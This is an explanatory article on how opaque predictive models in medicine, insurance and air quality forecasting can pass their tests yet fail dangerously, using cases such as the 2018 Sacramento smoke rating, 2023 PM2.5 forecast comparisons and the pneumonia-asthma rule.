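# Opaque predictive models in health, insurance and public safety: how they fail dangerously and what explanations can reveal

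## What is an opaque model, and why can it pass its tests and still be dangerous?

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it. Hospitals use these models to estimate which patients will get worse, insurers to estimate what a customer will cost, and public services to estimate hazards such as air pollution. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Opaque models sometimes give dangerous answers, as when one rated smoke-filled air as good during the 2018 California wildfires. A good test score protects against this less than people might expect, because of how developers build and test models.

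### How developers train and score a model

Developers begin with past cases whose outcomes they know. Each case has features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label, such as whether the patient had a stroke within a year. Training searches many possible rules for one whose predictions come close to the labels. A flexible enough rule can fit the training cases perfectly and still predict new cases badly, which is called overfitting. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives the example of a model that prices each house by its nearest match in the sales records. It is exactly right about every house in those records, because each house is its own nearest match, but it may be far off about a house still on the market. To detect overfitting, developers split the cases at random before training, fit the model on one part and test it on the other, called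 the held-out cases.

Recall, precision and accuracy are different measures of a model's performance. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous infection, and a model flags 40 patients, 8 of them infected. Recall is the share of real dangers that the model flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real dangers, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model gets right. It is a poor measure when the danger is rare, because this model is right about 966 patients, while a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 990.

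Unlike recall and precision, AUC does not depend on where the clinic sets the threshold for a flag. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

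AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss gross errors. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with a model for ovarian tumours that had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then steer women at very high risk of cancer away from the more extensive operation they need. They argue that no AUC value is enough to call a model useful. The choice of test cases can also raise the AUC. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a model in fertility medicine whose reported AUC was high partly because the sample contained many obvious cases.

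A random split tests a model on new people from the same place and period. External validation is a stricter test that uses data from places or times that played no part in building the model. Researchers sometimes split one dataset and call the result external validation, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls a misnomer. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had attempted external validation. Where studies reported both internal and external results, AUC was often lower on the external data by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

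### Complicated models and secret ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two senses of "black box". A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation, are the usual example. A model can also be a black box because it is proprietary, though it may be quite simple. One example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it.

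Anyone studying a complicated but published model at least knows which variables it uses and can probe its parts, while an outsider studying a secret model may not even be able to submit a test case. Owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it more complex, because a rival could reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs.

An interpretable model is built so that people can read how it reaches its predictions. Rudin gives a complete example that predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm found these rules in records from Florida, but a reader can check them against a case in seconds and can object to them. What counts as readable varies by field. For a table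 of patient data, it usually means few variables. That would make no sense for photographs, for which Rudin and her co-authors prefer models that compare parts of an image with known examples. For some systems, nobody has a readable version, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include language models among them.

People often use post-hoc explanations for opaque models. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, frequently a second, simpler model that imitates the first. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, which requires more than giving the same answers. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions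 but would wrongly attribute them to a variable the original never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would already need to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold supposedly interpretable models to the same standard, because the claim that a model is interpretable also needs to be checked.

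All this matters most in high-stakes decisions, which Rudin and Carlson distinguish by the risk of irreparable harm. A bad advertisement does little harm, even if the system repeats the mistake, but in a high-stakes decision a single false alarm or miss may do harm that can't be undone. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* draws a similar legal line. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, though it does not mention air quality readings. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

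### Why the held-out test inherits the fault

Randomly splitting records into training and test sets guards against overfitting because a chance pattern in one set rarely appears in the other. But a systematic fault distorts both sets alike, so a rule that fits the distortion scores higher on the test than a rule that ignores it. Three faults of this kind recur in health, insurance and public safety.

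Confounding occurs when a third factor creates a link between two others. At a hypothetical swimming pool, lifeguards stay within arm's reach of beginners. The held-out records cover 1,000 visits by beginners, with one rescue, and 1,000 visits by other swimmers, with five. A model that rates beginners as the safer group gets an AUC of 0.67 on these records, and one that treats everybody alike gets 0.5. A model that rates beginners as the group at higher risk gets 0.33, which is worse than guessing, but the manager needs that model to decide which swimmers can do without a lifeguard. The records are accurate, but they show what happens to beginners with a lifeguard beside them, and no column records the lifeguard's presence. Models of pneumonia risk made much the same mistake when they scored patients with asthma as low risk.

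D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) state in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the model with the best possible held-out score must include misleading associations when the training data differ in structure from the situation where people will use it. If anything, better optimisation makes this problem worse.

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a greengrocer builds a phone app to recognise ripe avocados, and photographs the ripe ones on the wooden counter and the unripe ones in their crates. An app that detects wood will do well on the held-out photographs and fail in a customer's kitchen. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) produced this effect on purpose in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars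 from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting by position, which predicted the answer in the training pictures as well as shape did.

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a model is trained to predict in place of the one that matters. For example, a town that wants to find its broken street lamps might train a model on residents' complaints, because it has a record of those. Repair crews will then be sent to the streets where residents complain most, even if other streets have more broken lamps. Testing the model on held-out cases can't expose this fault, because those cases are also labelled by complaints. Rudin and Carlson explain that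 training minimises only the measure that the developers chose.

External validation catches some of these faults, but only when the misleading pattern in the original data is missing or different in the new place. The avocado app would fail at once in another shop with a different counter. The other two models could score just as well in an outside test, because other pools also guard their beginners and other towns also log complaints.

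Even when the records have no such fault, two models with the same test score can follow different rules. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. The models in each set scored almost the same on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours that the ordinary test does not cover. This happened in medical imaging, predictions from health records and other fields.

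A model can also do harm when its predictions are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

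In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 50 survive six months with treatment and 30 without it. The model's AUC rises from 0.55 under the old policy to 0.65 under the new one, but 20 more patients die. A team that monitored only the AUC would record an improvement. The paper proves that this can happen however well the model performed earlier, including in external validation.

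That last model is not opaque. It uses one variable and anybody could read it, so being readable does not guarantee safety. But people can object to a rule they can read. A cancer specialist who saw "treat slow tumours, not fast ones" could answer that fast tumours are the ones that respond, and a swimming teacher who saw "beginners are low risk" would reject it at once. Both would be using domain knowledge, what experts in a field already know about causes and effects, to overrule a pattern that the data really do contain. The swimming teacher could not object to the rule after seeing only an AUC of 0.67. The idea to be tested is that an expert can reject a dangerous rule even when the data support it, but only if the expert can see the rule.

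## How did an air quality service call smoke-filled air good?

In early August 2018, while wildfires burned in California, Google rated the air in Sacramento as "good" and ideal for outdoor activities. Several other models rated it dangerously bad, and people reported that ash had covered their cars. The Bay Area Air Quality Management District (2018), the agency for the area around San Francisco, had a smoke advisory in force that week and expected unhealthy air on 8 August. Google's rating came from BreezoMeter, which supplied it with air quality data and kept its model secret. Rudin cites the case, from a *Sacramento Bee* report of 7 August by M. McGough, in arguing that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models.

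### What an air quality rating measures

The main danger in wildfire smoke is PM2.5, airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. These particles are about 30 times smaller than the width of a human hair and travel deep into the lungs, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Why Wildfire Smoke Can Be Dangerous Even When the Sky Looks Clear* (2026). Monitors report their mass in micrograms per cubic metre of air. Since few people know what 40 micrograms means for their health, governments convert the amounts of several pollutants into an air quality index, or AQI. KFF Health News' *Smoke-Filled Snapshot* (2018) explains that the American index, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes, runs from 0 to 500 in six categories: good, moderate, unhealthy for sensitive groups, unhealthy, very unhealthy and hazardous.

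A public table converts PM2.5 levels into air quality ratings. In the version used in 2018, which the California Air Resources Board's *Air near Sacramento 12 AM* reproduces, a 24-hour average of up to 12 micrograms per cubic meter was good and one above 250 was hazardous. Averaging over a whole day can hide the arrival of smoke. If the air holds 3 micrograms for 23 hours and smoke raises it to 200 for the last hour, the 24-hour average is about 11, which still counts as good, though a full day at 200 would be very unhealthy. The EPA's AirNow website therefore gives more weight to recent hours.

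Distance matters too, because a monitor measures only the air around it. J. Nathan Matias, a computational social scientist with a serious respiratory condition, lives on a hill above Ithaca, New York. Matias writes in *Is it safe to go outside?* that the air quality index on the hill can be a comfortable 10 when it is a dangerous 60 in the valley, a mile or two down the road.

An air quality service therefore has to determine how much pollution there is at a place and then convert that amount into a rating. Anybody can check the conversion. In Sacramento, the service underestimated the pollution and so rated the air good. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to treat smoke as harmless, which would have resembled the mistake about asthma and pneumonia.

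### What nobody knows about the 2018 error

Rudin asks how the method could have been so badly wrong and answers, "We will never find out". There is no known public account of the cause, and it isn't even certain that a machine learning model produced the rating.

The doubt comes from a statement BreezoMeter made four months earlier, just after Google introduced its air quality cards. Users had noticed Beijing's index drop from 187 to 42 within about 20 hours. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) printed BreezoMeter's reply, which said that weak winds had let particles build up and stronger winds had then dispersed them. The company added that Google's cards showed only the latest data from the government monitoring station nearest the city centre. The cards left out the traffic data, local weather and dispersion models that BreezoMeter said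 give a fuller picture.

If that was still true in August, the "good" rating for Sacramento was an official reading, perhaps an old one or one from a station that did not measure PM2.5. Rudin's comment that the EPA's index would have given a reliable result would then need some qualification. But Google may have switched to BreezoMeter's full model by August, and Rudin describes the source as a machine learning model. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model produced the rating, let alone how it worked.

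Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Most of BreezoMeter's reply about Beijing explained the city's weather rather than the model. That explanation may well have been right, but it would have sounded just as convincing if a faulty sensor had caused the drop.

*BreezoMeter Provides Most Accurate Air Quality Information in Face of California Wildfires* (Berzsenyi, 2020), a publicity article for BreezoMeter from that year's fire season, says that damage or power cuts can disable sensors, and that government stations are often far apart, may not measure PM2.5 and tend to report hours late. The article presents these as weaknesses of other providers and says that BreezoMeter was often the only one to show the smoke. It does not mention Sacramento, but any of these faults could have produced the rating there.

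With an inspectable service, people might have checked the points below. This is conjecture, since the real cause may have been something else.

- Which inputs did the rating use? If PM2.5 was missing, the air could look clean in thick smoke. Google's help page gives a similar example, of a station that reports good air during a dust storm because it measures only ozone.
- How much weight did each source carry? A model trained mostly on smokeless days would have had little reason to give fire data much influence.
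- How old was the latest reading? A time printed beside the rating would have answered this without any explanation method.
- Did a filter throw out the smoke? Google's present model removes irregular values before using them, and a sudden surge of real smoke could look like a broken sensor.

A service can't simply drop such a filter. *Malfunction at Billings air monitor station leads to inaccurate readings* (Lutz, 2026) reported the reverse error in Montana, where a faulty monitor made the air look hazardous on air quality apps.

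Ash and conflicting readings from other sources revealed the Sacramento error, though the ash was much weaker evidence. Ash particles are far larger than PM2.5 and usually fall within a few hundred feet of a fire, although big fires can carry them for miles, as the air quality scientist Suzanne Paulson explains in UCLA's *Is the air safe?* (2025). Ash on a car is therefore a poor guide to how much PM2.5 its owner is breathing, but it gave people a reason to doubt the rating and compare it with others. They discovered the error without any explanation of the model, and only after the smoke had arrived.

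### Los Angeles in January 2025

The same puzzle arose on a larger scale when fires burned through parts of Los Angeles in January 2025. *How scientists rushed to make L.A.'s actual air quality available* (Toussaint, 2025) reported that officials warned of a "toxic soup" in the air while the index on people's phones often looked reassuring. Many of the low readings were accurate this time, because the strong winds that spread the fires had also cleared much of the smoke. Paulson cycled to work on 15 January in air that was much cleaner than average for her part of the city. LAist reported that on one Monday evening, while firefighters were still working on the largest fires, the official index was between 30 and 60 across Los Angeles County, which is good to moderate.

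The index also does not cover the lead, chlorine and bromine that burning houses and cars released. California Air Resources Board's *Frequently Asked Questions about Wildfire Smoke, Ash & Air Quality* explains that toxic substances take days or weeks to measure and report, while particles take minutes or hours. Some of these substances travel on particles, so a low PM2.5 reading is still useful evidence. Paulson advised most people to trust the official index, except in and immediately around the burned areas, where the air could be worse than the index indicated.

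Some ratings were probably wrong. Paulson warned that individual values on apps could be "wildly inaccurate", partly because they may cover large areas or be averaged over long periods, and advised people to ignore them. During fires she preferred dense networks of cheap sensors. One sensor may be faulty or stand beside a barbecue, but several neighbouring ones together are a good guide. A resident could compare them to check whether a surprising rating was correct, which isn't possible with a single number on a phone.

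Google's help page gives two general reasons why a rating that seems too good may be correct. People can smell smoke at concentrations too low to matter for the index, and the smoke they see may be high above the ground. Both points are sound, and Paulson also makes the second. The page also acknowledges that data can arrive an hour or two late, that the model may place smoke a few miles from its true position, and that a search for a city can return a reading for a centre far from the user. Someone looking at one doubtful rating cannot tell which of these explanations applies.

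The page also doesn't make clear how Google arrives at a particular American rating. It describes a model that combines data from government monitors, satellites, smoke models, traffic and weather on a grid of 500-metre squares, but doesn't give the weight of each source. It lists the United States both among the countries where Google passes on station readings directly and among those where it uses the model. It also contradicts itself on whether the model uses commercial sensors. The EPA describes a different arrangement, in which Google Maps showed readings from government stations alongside those from PurpleAir's low-cost sensors, which were corrected with an EPA formula.

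### How often do smoke forecasts miss dangerous days?

Sacramento and Los Angeles show that a reassuring rating can be either wrong or right, but not how often each happens. Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?*, measured this for forecasts of the next 24 hours, which are harder to make than estimates of current air quality. They did not test BreezoMeter.

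The study covered 30 urban areas in the United States from May to October 2023. Removing days with missing data left 5,031 area-days, where an area-day is one day in one urban area. An area-day counted as high-pollution if PM2.5 exceeded 35 micrograms per cubic metre in any hour, and 219 did. The true values came from official monitors.

Four of the six forecasts simulate weather and chemistry: HRRR-Smoke and NAQFC from American government agencies, GEOS-CF from NASA, and CAMS from the European weather centre. HAQES averages several simulations. Aurora is an AI model that Microsoft trained on large amounts of weather and other Earth data, then adapted to air pollution. The researchers compared all six with persistence, which assumes that air quality will stay the same as it was that morning. The accuracy figures in the table's last column are calculated from their counts.

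| Forecast | High-pollution days caught (of 219) | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEOS-CF | 169 | 1,892 | 0.772 | 0.082 | 61.4% |
| CAMS | 79 | 41 | 0.361 | 0.658 | 96.4% |
| HAQES | 71 | 59 | 0.324 | 0.546 | 95.9% |
| Persistence | 69 | 7 | 0.315 | 0.908 | 96.9% |
| NAQFC | 64 | 130 | 0.292 | 0.332 | 94.3% |
| HRRR-Smoke | 27 | 7 | 0.123 | 0.794 | 96.0% |
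| Aurora | 25 | 7 | 0.114 | 0.781 | 96.0% |
| Always "clean" | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 95.6% |

Aurora, a large AI model, was right on 96.0% of days but missed 194 of the 219 dangerous ones. A forecast of clean air every day would have been right on 95.6% of days, because 4,812 of the 5,031 days were clean. Aurora was right on only 18 more days than that forecast, because it caught 25 dangerous days but raised 7 false alarms.

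Persistence correctly predicted 69 high-pollution days, all of which began with bad air. Aurora correctly predicted only 25, so it must have missed at least 44 days when a person could have seen the danger by checking a monitor that morning. In the nine western areas, which include Los Angeles and San Francisco, Aurora correctly predicted 1 of 37 high-pollution days. It raised no false alarms there, so its precision was 100%, and its accuracy was 97.8%.

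Accuracy is also a poor measure of GEOS-CF, which has by far the lowest accuracy in the table but caught more than twice as many dangerous days as any other forecast. It is still not a good warning system, because only about one in twelve of its warnings was right, and people who stayed indoors for every warning would soon start ignoring them.

The comparison somewhat favours persistence. Persistence starts from the same monitors that supply the true values, while the researchers averaged each forecast over a radius of 50 or 60 kilometres, which can flatten a local peak. Aurora also predicts PM2.5 only every 12 hours, so it can miss a plume that comes and goes in between. But persistence uses a single number for the whole day and still caught nearly three times as many high-pollution days. Whether a missed warning came from the model's design or its timetable hardly matters to someone with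 asthma who is deciding whether to go out.

### Why average error rewards the wrong forecast

Developers usually judge air quality forecasts by measures such as the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true values. This has the same weakness as accuracy. In an invented example, 4 days in 100 are smoky. Forecast A is off by 2 micrograms on each clean day and 100 on each smoky day, so its average error is 5.9. Forecast B is off by 6 on each clean day and 20 on each smoky day, so its average error is 6.6. A developer who minimised the average error would choose A, even though it fails to predict the smoke.

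Measures that let errors in opposite directions cancel out can be even worse. Matias points to Chicago in late June 2023, when PM2.5 rose well above 100 micrograms. All six forecasts were far too low during the smoke, and some were too high after it cleared. On some measures, the two errors would cancel out and make such a forecast look reliable, even though someone following it might have gone outside in the smoke and stayed inside afterwards.

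Besides recall and precision, Berlinghieri and colleagues introduced mean excess exposure, a measure closer to the decisions people make. It assumes that someone must spend one hour outside and picks the hour with the lowest forecast, then compares the pollution in that hour with the pollution in the day's cleanest hour. If the air held 40 micrograms in the chosen hour and 25 in the cleanest, the excess is 15. Averaged over the high-pollution days, the excess was 19.3 micrograms with persistence, which gives every hour the same forecast. CAMS, NAQFC and GEOS-CF reduced it to between 10 and 11, but Aurora reduced it only to 18.4.

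So a forecast can help people choose when to go out without helping them decide whether to go out at all. CAMS correctly timed the two highest peaks in Chicago but badly underestimated the smoke. Excess exposure depends only on which hour has the lowest forecast, so halving every prediction would not change it. AUC doesn't detect this kind of error either, as the ovarian cancer example showed.

### A known mechanism did not guarantee a warning

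The simulations did better than Aurora overall, but they also missed heavy smoke. HRRR-Smoke correctly forecast only two more high-pollution days than Aurora. In September 2023, smoke from fires in northwestern California and Oregon pushed PM2.5 in San Francisco to nearly 100 micrograms per cubic meter. None of the six forecasts went above 35, although the morning reading was already high and officials issued alerts. In June 2023, readings in Philadelphia passed 300, and NAQFC, CAMS, HAQES and Aurora all failed to capture the main trends or the scale of the pollution.

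These simulations are complex, but scientists know which processes they represent and which they leave out. HRRR-Smoke, for example, counts only smoke from fires that satellites detect and ignores traffic and industry, so Berlinghieri and colleagues could expect it to underestimate pollution before seeing any results. *Improving air quality forecasts*, an MIT Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy interview with the researchers, adds that all five forecasts that don't use AI leave out important data. Forecasters can use this knowledge to decide what to fix first, though it did not help anyone in San Francisco.

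The researchers could also learn much about Aurora without reading its internal calculations, because Microsoft had disclosed how it trained the model. Aurora receives information about wildfires only through CAMS data. Microsoft also adapted it to air pollution by training it to reproduce CAMS's reconstructions of past air, which can differ substantially from monitor readings when there is wildfire smoke. The reconstructions are therefore a proxy for actual pollution levels, and held-out CAMS data used for testing would have the same kinds of errors. The researchers expect that training on monitor readings would help, but they did not retrain Aurora to confirm their diagnosis.

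These figures all describe the versions tested for 2023. The American weather agencies replaced NAQFC's model in 2024 and reported a large improvement. Developers of newer AI models now use Aurora as a benchmark, and some of their evaluations look at pollution peaks separately. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025) found that Aurora tended to underestimate intense local pollution even when CAMS data were treated as the truth. *AirMPA* (2026) compares its model with Aurora and CAMS on extreme pollution and at American monitoring stations. One of its measures is the critical success index, which divides the number of dangerous events caught by the total of events caught, events missed and false alarms, so correct forecasts of clean air do not count. On the 2023 figures, Aurora would score 0.11, persistence would score 0.31, and always forecasting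 clean air would score zero.

Averages over the map can mislead much as averages over time do. In *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution* (2026), a new model predicted PM2.5 three days ahead with lower error than Aurora over 79% of the Earth's surface, but over only about half of the land, where people live.

A different kind of check compares a model's output with domain knowledge. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) examined whether Aurora's forecasts keep nitrogen gases and ozone in the proportions that sunlight-driven chemistry requires. Aurora reproduced some of the broad pattern, but in many places it predicted negative concentrations, which are physically impossible. A chemist could reject those forecasts without comparing them with a monitor reading. The finding concerns gases, so it does not explain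 the missed smoke. The same check would not have helped in Sacramento either, because "good" was a possible value for the air, even though it was false.

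## Why did models learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that the predictions could help decide who could stay at home. One model produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home when they needed intensive care. The researchers found the fault by reading the model before any patient's treatment depended on it, whereas people in Sacramento noticed the error there only after the smoke had arrived.

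### The pneumonia project

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care. Patients with mild cases were also usually more comfortable at home, so the project aimed to find as many people as possible who could safely stay there. Its main results had appeared earlier in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult patients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 or 1988. About 11% of them died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

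One of the eight was a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers. It used all 46 features in the records, including asthma. The 1997 paper already describes such networks as black boxes, and says it is hard to see what they have learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

Another method learned rules that people could read. One rule rated patients under 23 as low risk if they had enough oxygen in their blood. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how these rules were made cautious. The doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients rated low risk, so the program treated false reassurance as a worse error than a false alarm. When false reassurance counted 30 times as much, the rules rated 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them had died. These rules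 were right about only 45% of all patients, compared with 90% when both errors counted equally, but they suited the doctors' purpose much better.

Even a heavy penalty for false reassurance could not protect asthmatics. Most asthmatics in the records had survived, so the test counted a low-risk rating for them as correct.

People often cite the project as a case where an opaque model was much more accurate than a readable one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up a weight for each feature. Those figures come from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, which Cooper and colleagues described in 2005. Its models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care.

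The gap of 0.09 in AUC between the network and logistic regression overstates how much accuracy a readable model loses. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

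### What the researchers read and what they presumed

Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked doctors about the asthma rule after the rule learner produced it. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. Early, aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

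None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so this explanation came from the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, not from the rule itself. Caruana and colleagues stated it as fact in 2015, but in 2017 Caruana qualified each part of it with "probably".

The researchers saw in the rules that asthma was linked to lower risk, and presumed that the neural network had learned this pattern from the same data. This was a reasonable guess, especially as logistic regression had learned the pattern too, but they never confirmed it. The story is often retold as though they had found the pattern in the network itself. No hospital used the network to make decisions about patients.

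The team could probably have corrected how the network treated asthma. They considered retraining it without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling asthmatics as if they had died. They rejected the network because they did not know what else might need correcting. Caruana and colleagues suggest, hypothetically, that pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The rules could not show whether the network had learned other such patterns, because different models trained on the same data may pick up different ones. Years later, a readable additive model showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, which the team had not recognised in the 1990s.

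The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had given asthma a negative weight despite its simplicity, but they could see that weight and change it. Even a readable model may take time to check, since the rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each.

### How good treatment makes an illness look harmless

Suppose, as an invented example, that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 90% receive intensive care, and the death rate is 8% with it and 20% without it. Out of 1,000 asthmatics, 72 of the 900 in intensive care die, as do 20 of the other 100. The total is 92 deaths, or 9.2%, so asthmatics look safer than other patients. If a hospital relied on that figure and denied all 1,000 intensive care, 200 would die instead of 92.

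This is confounding by treatment, as at the swimming pool, with intensive care in place of the lifeguard. With the same disease and the same treatment, the rule would change if hospitals admitted a different share of asthmatics to intensive care:

| Asthmatics who receive intensive care | Their recorded death rate | Compared with 11% for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | Asthma looks protective |
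| 75% | 11% | Asthma looks irrelevant |
| 50% | 14% | Asthma looks dangerous |

External validation would therefore expose the fault only in hospitals with different habits.

The same error appears in the weights of a logistic regression, which works with the odds of dying, meaning the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. In the records, the odds are 0.092/0.908, or about 0.10, for asthmatics and 0.11/0.89, or about 0.12, for other patients. The weight for asthma is the natural logarithm of the asthmatics' odds divided by the other patients' odds, which is about −0.20. Without intensive care, the odds for asthmatics would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the weight would be about +0.70. A doctor deciding who can safely do without intensive care needs this second weight, which training on these records does not produce.

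Deleting the asthma feature would not solve the problem. If one patient in ten had asthma, a model that could not identify them would give every patient a risk of 10.8%, only about half the risk that asthmatics face without intensive care. The real records also included wheezing, which a model might use as a partial substitute for asthma.

### Risk under current care

The 9.2% figure is a correct estimate of the risk if doctors keep treating such patients as they did when the data were collected. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this the risk under current care. As Caruana points out, an insurer setting money aside for future treatment may need exactly this number. But a doctor considering sending an asthmatic home needs a prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen if the patient did or did not receive a particular treatment.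 In the example, the risk without intensive care is 20%. More records from the same hospitals would make the 9.2% estimate more precise but would not bring the model any closer to 20%.

QRISK3, which British doctors use to help decide who should take statins, has the same problem as the pneumonia models. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored the fact that some people in their data started taking statins during that time. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people started taking the drug that the doctor is now considering.

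Adding treatment to the model as another feature may not help. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk developed from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one hypothetical woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. The difference is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so it isn't a reason for her to stop taking it. A pneumonia model that included intensive care as a feature could go wrong in the same way. If doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, it might appear from the records that intensive care increased the risk of death.

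Some datasets include only patients who received the treatment in question. A review covered 58 studies of models for ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. The larger pneumonia dataset has a similar gap, because it contains only hospital patients and the researchers wanted to know who could stay at home.

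### What happens after a hospital starts using the model

A validation study tests a model under one treatment policy, but hospitals use such models to change that policy. *From algorithms to action* (2022) concludes that a model can therefore pass the study and still harm patients. The earlier radiotherapy example showed that the AUC can even rise as more patients die.

In the asthma example, the AUC would probably fall, because withholding intensive care would harm patients whom the model rated as safer and raise their death rate above everybody else's. Withholding radiotherapy, by contrast, harmed patients who already had the worse outlook, so it widened the gap that the model had predicted. A hospital that monitored the pneumonia model would discover the problem only after patients had died, when it counted 200 deaths among asthmatics instead of the predicted 92.

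A falling AUC can also mean that a model is helping patients. If doctors give extra treatment to the patients whom the model rates as high risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die and the predictions look worse. A hospital that then withdrew the model would harm its patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked through eight combinations that differ in whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. The new policy did harm in two of the four cases where the AUC rose and in two of the four where it fell. So a change in AUC means little unless we know what the hospital did before.

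Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. In a calibrated model, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. They proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital introduces it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the model changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the change had no effect.

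These proofs cover a deliberately simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. Real hospitals are messier, as the 90% figure in the asthma example shows. Even so, van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus too much on predictive performance.

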